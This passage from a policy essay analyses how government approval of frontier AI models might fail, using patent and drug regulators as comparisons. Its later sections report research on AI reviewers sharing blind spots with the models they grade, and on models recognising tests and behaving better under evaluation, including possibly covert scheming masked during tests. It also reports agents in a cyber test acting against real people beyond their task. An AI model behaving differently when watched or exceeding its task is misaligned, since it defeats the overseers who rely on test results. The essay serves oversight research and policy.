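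The essay also objects that large companies can bear the cost of approval more easily than start-ups can, and that a licence for software that produces speech might violate the First Amendment. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that approval rules would be constitutional and that Congress could let an agency adapt them as the technology changes. The AI Now Institute points out that American courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws in 2024. Congress would therefore have to explicitly allow the agency to adapt the rules, or companies could challenge each revised test in court.

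### Patents, drugs and AI models compared

Comparing workloads requires an estimate of how many AI models would need review. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts about 14 to 16 new models a year trained with at least a tenth of the computing power of the largest training run so far, with a plausible range of 6 to 35.

The figures for patents and drugs come from the evidence in earlier sections.

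| | US patents | US drugs | Frontier AI models in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases a year | 300,000–500,000 applications | About 120 approvals, plus refusals | About 15 |
| Hours per review | About 19 | 7,849 for a new molecular entity or biologic | Not published (1,920 in the earlier example) |
| Default outcome | Grant | Refusal | Release, though the MONITOR Act would reverse this |
| Burden of proof | On the examiner | On the company | Not set by law |
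| Evidence submitted | The applicant's description, claims and known prior art | Controlled trials that the FDA follows as they happen | Developers' tests and access to the model, with no standard design |
| Speed of change | Text largely fixed once granted | Molecule fixed | Replaced within 10–15 months and modified in between |
| Correcting a false approval | Reexamination or a lawsuit | New warnings, suspension or withdrawal | Fast for closed models, impossible for downloaded copies |

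AI testers do similar work to patent examiners, because both search for defects that nobody has pointed out to them. The default outcome is currently similar too. The promotion studies are therefore a useful guide to what happens when testers lose time, although the size of the effect may be very different. AI models are closer to drugs in caseload and potential harm. If Congress made approval compulsory, the evidence on FDA deadlines and delays would become more relevant. The findings on patent fees apply least, because no developer pays the government when it approves a model.

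The estimate of 15 models a year depends on a threshold that rises with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning used the fixed threshold in the European Union's AI Act, $10^{25}$ computing operations, and counted about 30 models in April 2025. They forecast 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. Their figures leave out modified versions, which could add many more.

Even counting existing AI models requires some investigation. To find those from lesser-known developers, the research group Epoch AI searched public leaderboards for unusually high test scores. The FDA does not need to search for drug trials this way because companies must register them.

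### Few cases and few developers

By May 2026 the US testing centre had agreements with five developers. NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which built on earlier partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CIO Dive. If each developer supplied an equal share of the models, the centre would lose a fifth of its cases when one left, along with much of its knowledge of that company's work. Losing any one applicant would barely affect a patent office.

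Fees could increase this dependence. If five developers equally shared the $84 million cost of a fully equipped centre, each would pay $16.8 million, or 20 percent of the budget. By comparison, a single drug application brings in about 0.3 percent of the FDA's planned fee revenue. Making the fees mandatory, as the Ada Lovelace Institute proposes, would stop a company from withholding them in protest but not from lobbying Congress to cut them. The AI Now Institute points out that evaluators may also depend on computing power rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which sell their own AI products.

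Developers also depend on the agency. A developer that releases several models a year will soon need its approval again, so it has a reason not to mislead reviewers. Reviewers who see the same few companies repeatedly can learn how each one builds and tests its models.

With so few cases, however, the agency could hardly use statistics to discover that its decisions were getting worse. Suppose the share of approvals that were mistaken doubled from 10 to 20 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this, a researcher would need about 200 approvals from before the change and 200 from after it. The US patent office decides that many cases in less than a day, and the FDA approves that many drugs in under two years. At 15 models a year, an AI agency would need more than 13 years to collect each group. It would have to check individual decisions instead, for example by having a second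 team test the same model independently.

### Taking a model back

A developer can withdraw a closed model faster than a drug company can recall pills, because the model runs on computers the developer controls. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in this way. Withdrawal does not undo harm already done or recover a stolen or downloaded copy, but it limits the damage from a false approval.

In Carpenter's model of drug approval, waiting for more evidence has value. That value should be higher when a mistake is permanent. By this reasoning, reviewers should demand more evidence before a developer publishes a model's weights, which it cannot take back, than before it opens a service that it can shut down. The current White House framework reportedly does the opposite by leaving out open-weight models.

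Releasing a model early and finishing the tests later also requires a regulator that can make companies finish them. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. AI companies might be quicker, since their tests take less time than clinical trials, but a model could be obsolete before a slow developer finished testing it.

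### Knowing when to stop testing

A drug reviewer can often calculate how much a trial has ruled out. If none of $n$ patients suffers liver failure, the highest rate $p$ that remains plausible at the usual 95 percent confidence level comes from:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a trial of 3,000 patients produces no cases, the reviewer can be fairly confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, assuming future patients resemble those in the trial.

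The same calculation works for 3,000 harmless responses from an AI model only if future prompts resemble the test prompts. Attackers look for unusual prompts. Someone who finds one that defeats the safeguards can reuse and share it, so a failure that was extremely rare in testing may become common within days.

The FDA and drug companies also agree in advance on endpoints, the outcomes a trial will measure, such as survival or tumor size. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants similar endpoints for AI, with thresholds a model must meet. For example, a threshold might require that a skilled team with a fixed number of hours and full access fail to get working attack code from the model. Someone would still have to choose the team, the hours and the target, and show that passing the test predicts safety in use.

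Reviewers do not yet have an accepted version of such a test. The AI Now Institute criticizes red-teaming because companies usually choose the methods and measures themselves. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, discusses proposals to test models before developers use them to build their successors, and similarly asks who would set the criteria and decide that a model was safe enough. Without an accepted test, one reviewer could reasonably stop after 200 hours and another after 2,000, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

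## Failures to expect in AI model approval

No government has run in-depth approval of frontier models for long enough to measure how often it makes mistakes. The eight forecasts here are therefore inferred from patent offices, drug regulators and experiments with AI help, adjusted for how AI models differ from patent applications and drugs. Each forecast includes a rough probability that the failure would appear within five years wherever its conditions hold. These probabilities are judgments rather than calculations, and a few years of measurement could prove some of them wrong.

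### Release by default when the window closes

If a developer may release a model once the review window closes, an unfinished review has the same result as one that finds no problems. Patent examiners are in a similar position when they have no time to build an objection, and they grant more patents as their review time shrinks.

In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a proposed framework that would require the Commerce Department's testing centre to evaluate models before release but would not let it block them. Developers could release a model if the centre did not finish in time, so the strength of the requirement would depend on the centre's staffing. The White House order of the same month likewise offers up to 30 days of access and makes no provision for unfinished tests. Under either arrangement, models will probably be released before testing is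 finished whenever more arrive than the testers can handle.

Testers could make incomplete testing visible by filing a test plan before the 30-day review starts and publishing the share of planned tests still unfinished on the last day. One automatic two-week extension for unfinished reviews would help, but it would delay the developer by two weeks, and testers might come to plan on 44 days instead of 30.

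This failure has a probability of about 85 percent because it follows almost directly from the rule. Officials may still step in informally when a model worries them, as they did with GPT-5.6. Unfinished reviews would then do the most harm when a model attracts little attention.

### Decisions bunched at the deadline

A fixed window gives a team little reason to finish early. If the tests seem to show no problems on day 12, the testers can use the remaining days to check the results. If the results are worrying, the team will probably argue with the developer until the deadline on day 30. At the FDA, approvals peak just before the deadline. An AI agency should show the same pattern if outsiders notice when it misses a deadline.

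Bunching of decisions near the deadline is easy to detect even with about 15 models a year. If decisions were spread evenly over the second half of a 30-day window, about three of the 15 would fall in the last three days, and the chance of eight or more doing so would be below 1 percent.

Late decisions do harm only if they are worse than earlier ones, and the studies of drug safety disagree about whether they are. The probability that decisions will bunch late is about 80 percent, and the probability that the late decisions will contain more errors is closer to 50 percent.

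An agency could make testers lock their findings on day 24 and give the last six days to a reviewer who took no part in the tests. This would cut testing time by a fifth. In the earlier example of one model and a team with 1,920 hours, the chance of missing a flaw would rise from 10 to 16 percent. The reviewer would have to catch more than a third of the missed flaws to make up for the lost testing time.

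### Quick benchmarks in place of slow investigation

Under pressure, a team will probably keep the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score, and cut the investigation of unexpected behaviour. The benchmark can give a result overnight, while an evaluator looking for unexpected behaviour may work for three weeks and find nothing. Patent examiners make a similar choice when they search American patents and skip foreign-language publications.

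The risk is greatest where managers or legislators count completed evaluations, and it also grows when testing starts late. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) compares today's tests with checking a computer chip only at the end of the production line, which shows that the chip failed but not which step went wrong. Taylor, who helped set up the US testing centre and now runs an AI company, wants evaluators to work alongside developers during training, which would give them months to investigate before a 30-day window opened.

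The best early sign that evaluations are replacing open-ended investigation is a fall in the share of staff hours spent on it, particularly in months with several models to review. An agency could also count the problems its staff find that no benchmark was designed to detect. If that count falls while the number of evaluations rises, the replacement has probably begun.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to put the unmeasured work in a separate job. An agency with 12 evaluators could assign four of them to investigation and give them no quota. At $350,000 per employee, the four would cost $1.4 million a year, and the agency would have to defend months in which they found nothing. Without this separation, the probability of this failure is about 80 percent.

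### Leniency where income depends on release

A reviewer that earns more when it approves products has an incentive to approve them. After 1991, the US patent office came to depend on fees from granted patents, and the grant rate rose most for the applicants who paid the most. The American testing centre doesn't have this incentive because developers don't pay for its reviews.

Private auditors may soon have a reason to be lenient, because an auditor whose client can replace it next year has more to lose from a harsh report than from a lenient one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent organizations for verification instead of government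 testing.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed that frontier developers jointly fund a testing body modeled on the organization that oversees American stockbrokers. Taylor objects that this puts the measurement inside the institutions it is supposed to measure. Joint funding would at least stop a single developer from firing an auditor over a report. But all the members would gain from a lower standard, and five or six of them could easily agree on one.

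The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that developers pay into a common fund and that a federal clearinghouse assign auditors. Developers could no longer keep an auditor who already understands their systems, so audits would take longer. The fee would also be optional, and the developers with the most to hide could decline to pay.

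Regulators could track how often developers change auditors after a critical report, and compare the findings of auditors who depend heavily on one client with those of auditors who don't. The probability of leniency is about 70 percent where developers choose and pay their own auditors, and perhaps 15 percent for an agency funded by taxes or by a fee unrelated to its decisions.

### Wearing down reviewers with minor versions

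Repeated reviews also give a flawed model more chances to pass by luck. Suppose reviewers have a 30 percent chance of missing a model's flaw. If the developer submits three versions without fixing it, and a new team reviews each from scratch, the chance that at least one version passes is 66 percent. A company that releases an update every few weeks, believing each is an improvement, will produce the same result without intending to.

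Refused patent applicants can refile almost without limit, and the patent office seems to grant more readily in fields where they usually refile. An AI agency would face similar pressure to approve if developers could resubmit easily and a small change triggered a full review. But if small changes needed no review, ten of them could add up to a different model that the agency had never reviewed.

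The draft Great American AI Act would require a new public report when a developer makes a "substantial modification" to a deployed model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A company could avoid the report by splitting one substantial modification into several smaller ones that don't individually qualify.

Reviewers could instead compare each version with the last one that received a full review, and repeat every test that an earlier version failed. The agency could also charge developers the full cost of repeat reviews. These measures would burden honest developers too. For example, a company that fixed a dangerous flaw overnight would have to wait for reviewers to repeat the old tests before it could release the fix.

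Agencies should record how many times each model returns, how many hours reviewers spend on each return, and how often a model passes without a documented fix. Falling hours and a rising pass rate together would be a bad sign. The probability of this failure is only about 60 percent, because a handful of developers deal with the same reviewers repeatedly and have more to lose from annoying them than a patent applicant does.

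### Exemptions and fast lanes

When review delays become a serious problem, officials can shorten the queue by exempting some applicants. The European Union postponed its medical-device rules when reviewers fell behind. The FDA promised some companies decisions in one or two months while it was losing staff. The American framework for AI reportedly already excludes open-weight models.

Early access for "trusted partners" may be becoming a second kind of fast lane. The Federation of American Scientists points out that there are no published criteria for who qualifies. If reviews became slower, companies left off the list would have a strong reason to lobby for a place on it, and with enough partners, early access would resemble a release.

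A queue can also form suddenly. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people, outside their task, during a cyber test. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and was able to resume most testing around the start of October. The pause was responsible, and the institute cannot block releases. An agency whose approval was compulsory would have had to delay every model that needed those tests or approve some without them.

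A backlog has about a 70 percent chance of leading to new exemptions. The simplest safeguard is an expiry date. Each exemption could lapse after six months unless the agency publicly renewed it and explained why. Renewals would take up staff time during a backlog, when the agency has least to spare, and a lapsed exemption could force a popular product off the market. The share of new frontier models that go through the full review is worth tracking. If it falls while the official standard stays the same, the agency is weakening the rule without saying so.

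### Needless delay where the burden lies on the developer

The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so a shortage of reviewers would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones. Reviewers would also have a reason to keep asking for more evidence, as drug reviewers do, because a mistaken approval is easier to notice than a delay. The problem would be worse for AI than for drugs because there is no accepted test for how much evidence is enough.

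Other bills assign the burden of proof differently. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Trahan has since revised, would have let the government halt a model in an emergency. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the developer could then seek a fast hearing at which the Secretary of Commerce had to justify the order. This would protect developers from orders based on vague fears, but an agency without the staff to build a case would struggle to keep a dangerous model off the market.

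An agency could detect needless delay by recording how many days each file waits with nobody working on it and how often a request for more evidence changes the decision. If nine in ten requests don't change the decision, most of them are probably a way to put off deciding.

Requiring written reasons for every delay would discourage vague requests. Publishing the tests in advance would let developers prepare, but they could prepare too well. Taylor replies that the cryptography protecting federal systems is public and that people trust it partly for that reason. The comparison is imperfect, because a developer can train a model on published questions and raise its score without making it safer. An agency could publish its methods and keep some of the questions secret.

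There is about a 75 percent chance of substantial needless delay under a law like the MONITOR Act. A well-staffed agency might avoid most of that delay. The Office of Rep. Trahan puts the cost of such staffing at $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 in the draft Great American AI Act.

### Errors that AI reviewers share with the models they test

A short-staffed agency will use AI systems to grade answers, read transcripts and look for flaws. If the AI reviewer makes the same mistake as the model under review, it will mark the mistake as correct and nobody will look further.

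Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the risk with a standard formula. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is:

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two models each accept 10 percent of false claims. If their errors were unrelated, 1 percent of false claims would get past both. Using one method of reading the models' internal activity, the researchers found an average correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family. At that correlation, 4.2 percent would get past both. For models from different families, the average was 0.26, which gives 3.3 percent.

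Choosing a reviewer from another company therefore helps less than it seems to. In the same example, a same-family reviewer that accepted only 5 percent of false claims would reduce shared errors to 2.9 percent. The measured benefit was even weaker, with models from different families sharing slightly fewer errors under one method and slightly more under another.

Adding more AI reviewers doesn't help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families answer 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The calculation is:

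$$\text{effective votes} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of models and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors, which was 0.39. Adding more similar models could never raise the total above about 2.6 effective votes. All nine models were wrong on 5.1 percent of the questions, and when they were unanimous they were right 91 percent of the time. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on three sets of questions, but they had an advantage because the majority view of human annotators defined the right answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a milder result for ten other models, which were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

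AI reviewers also seem to favor models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's. But the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51 percent to 41. Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher marks, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

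These experiments mostly used models far behind today's, which should make fewer mistakes. But the remaining mistakes may be harder for another model to catch, because Goel and colleagues found that errors grew more alike as models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same, even for models from different companies. In one of its data sets, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. None of this research tested AI reviewers on a real release decision.

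A model may also behave well only because it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test transcript as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, and the newest model from each closed developer did best. The study measured whether models can tell the difference, but not whether they act on it.

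There are some signs that AI models behave better when they recognise a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI, which trained models not to scheme. The training reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation, so the paper suggests that part of the improvement may have come from recognising the test. In that case, an AI reviewer and a human reviewer would read the same reassuring transcript and find nothing to object to. The UK AI Security Institute warns in its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that if models can recognise tests, the results may be a poor guide to how they behave in real use.

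The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* describes how the institute tries to measure whether models recognize its tests. Staff count how often a model mentions being tested, ask models to tell tests from real work, and compare the tests with records of their own everyday use of Anthropic's coding tool. Some recognition may be unavoidable, because few companies let an AI system make very high-stakes decisions, and a model asked to make one has good reason to suspect a test.

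Gorbett and colleagues offer an early-warning check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. A tester gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72." If both models accept both claims, they have certainly shared an error. The check misses cases in which both accept the false claim and reject the true one, and in some of the comparisons these made up most of the shared errors. An agency would get a fuller picture by planting flaws in models and recording how many the AI reviewer misses in models from its own developer and in models from others.

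As a safeguard, people could check a random fifth of the material in which the AI reviewer found nothing wrong, without seeing its verdict. This would use up much of the time the AI had saved. There is about an 85 percent chance that AI reviewers share important blind spots with the models they test. The chance that this changes a release decision within five years is lower, perhaps 50 percent, because people and outside testers will catch some of the errors.

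### Three models in one month

Suppose three developers each submit a model on the same day to a team of 12 evaluators, who have 30 days and a total of 1,920 working hours. Each model has one serious flaw. As in the earlier example, the team would have a 10 percent chance of missing a model's flaw if it spent all its hours on that model. Here it divides them equally, so each model gets 640 hours.

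In this example, an AI tool doubles the speed at which the team finds most flaws. But one flaw in five lies in a blind spot that the tool shares with the AI models. The team finds those flaws at half its unaided speed, because it now spends much of its time on what the tool reports. Halving the speed is a fairly mild assumption. When British breast-screening readers used AI, the share they found of the cancers it had not marked fell from 71 to 39 percent, which is a 60 percent drop in speed in the search model.

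| | Hours per model | Chance of missing a flaw, no blind spots | Chance of missing a flaw, with blind spots | Chance of missing at least one of the three, with blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 evaluators, no AI | 640 | 46% | 46% | 85% |
| 12 evaluators with AI | 640 | 22% | 31% | 67% |
| 6 evaluators with AI | 320 | 46% | 54% | 90% |

If the team doesn't use AI, it will probably let at least one flawed model through. Under the present rules, the developer could release that model on day 31, with three reviews recorded as completed on time.

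Adding the AI tool improves the reviews if the staff stays the same, even though the tool misses some kinds of flaw. If the staff is also cut from 12 people to six, the reviews are worse than they were with 12 people and no AI. The tool would have to make the search about 2.6 times as fast, not just twice as fast, for six people to match the original 12. A manager who looked only at how quickly the tool finds known kinds of flaw would think the staff cut had done no harm.

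Shared blind spots also make several failures at once more likely. If the three models all have the same type of flaw, the smaller team has a 19 percent chance of missing all three, compared with 15 percent if the types were unrelated. The unaided team of 12 has a 10 percent chance of missing all three.

Scheduling could help as much as the tool. If the models arrived ten days apart, each with its own 30-day window, the team would have 50 days and could give each model about 1,070 hours. Without AI, the chance of missing a given flaw would fall from 46 to 28 percent. The last developer would wait up to 20 days longer, and the plan works only if no fourth model arrives in the meantime.

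### Whether a small expert body could escape

A reasonable objection is that these forecasts describe mass review, which is very different from AI testing. A patent examiner decides thousands of obscure cases under a quota, while a team that reviews 15 famous models a year has no quota, knows each developer well and can expect journalists to study its mistakes. Its members could often earn more elsewhere, so many of them presumably care about the work. The UK institute's response to its testing accident supports this view. It published an account of what happened and stopped the riskiest tests until it had tightened internet access and added live monitoring.

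Expertise should help most against bunching, careless benchmarks and minor versions, because reviewers control much of how those are handled. It helps less when the team lacks hours or access. Taylor recalls that the original American team was small and excellent but had neither the funding nor the access to work inside the leading companies. Even the British institute depends on the companies' goodwill. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute faced losing access to both companies' new models in September 2026, and that Anthropic had already declined to give it access once that month.

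The American centre is also not closely watched at present. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes how it has stopped publishing its assessments and how, in August, Congress began asking why. When a famous model comes out, journalists can't see which tests the centre skipped.

An agency could settle much of this argument by planting flaws in test models, without telling the evaluators which ones, and comparing how many they missed in quiet and busy months. About 25 to 30 flaws in each period should be enough to detect a rise in misses from 10 to 46 percent, and one model could contain several. If the evaluators caught as many in busy months as in quiet ones, the objection would be largely right about workload. To show that they were also independent, the evaluators would have to publish findings that embarrassed a developer and still receive that developer's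 next model.
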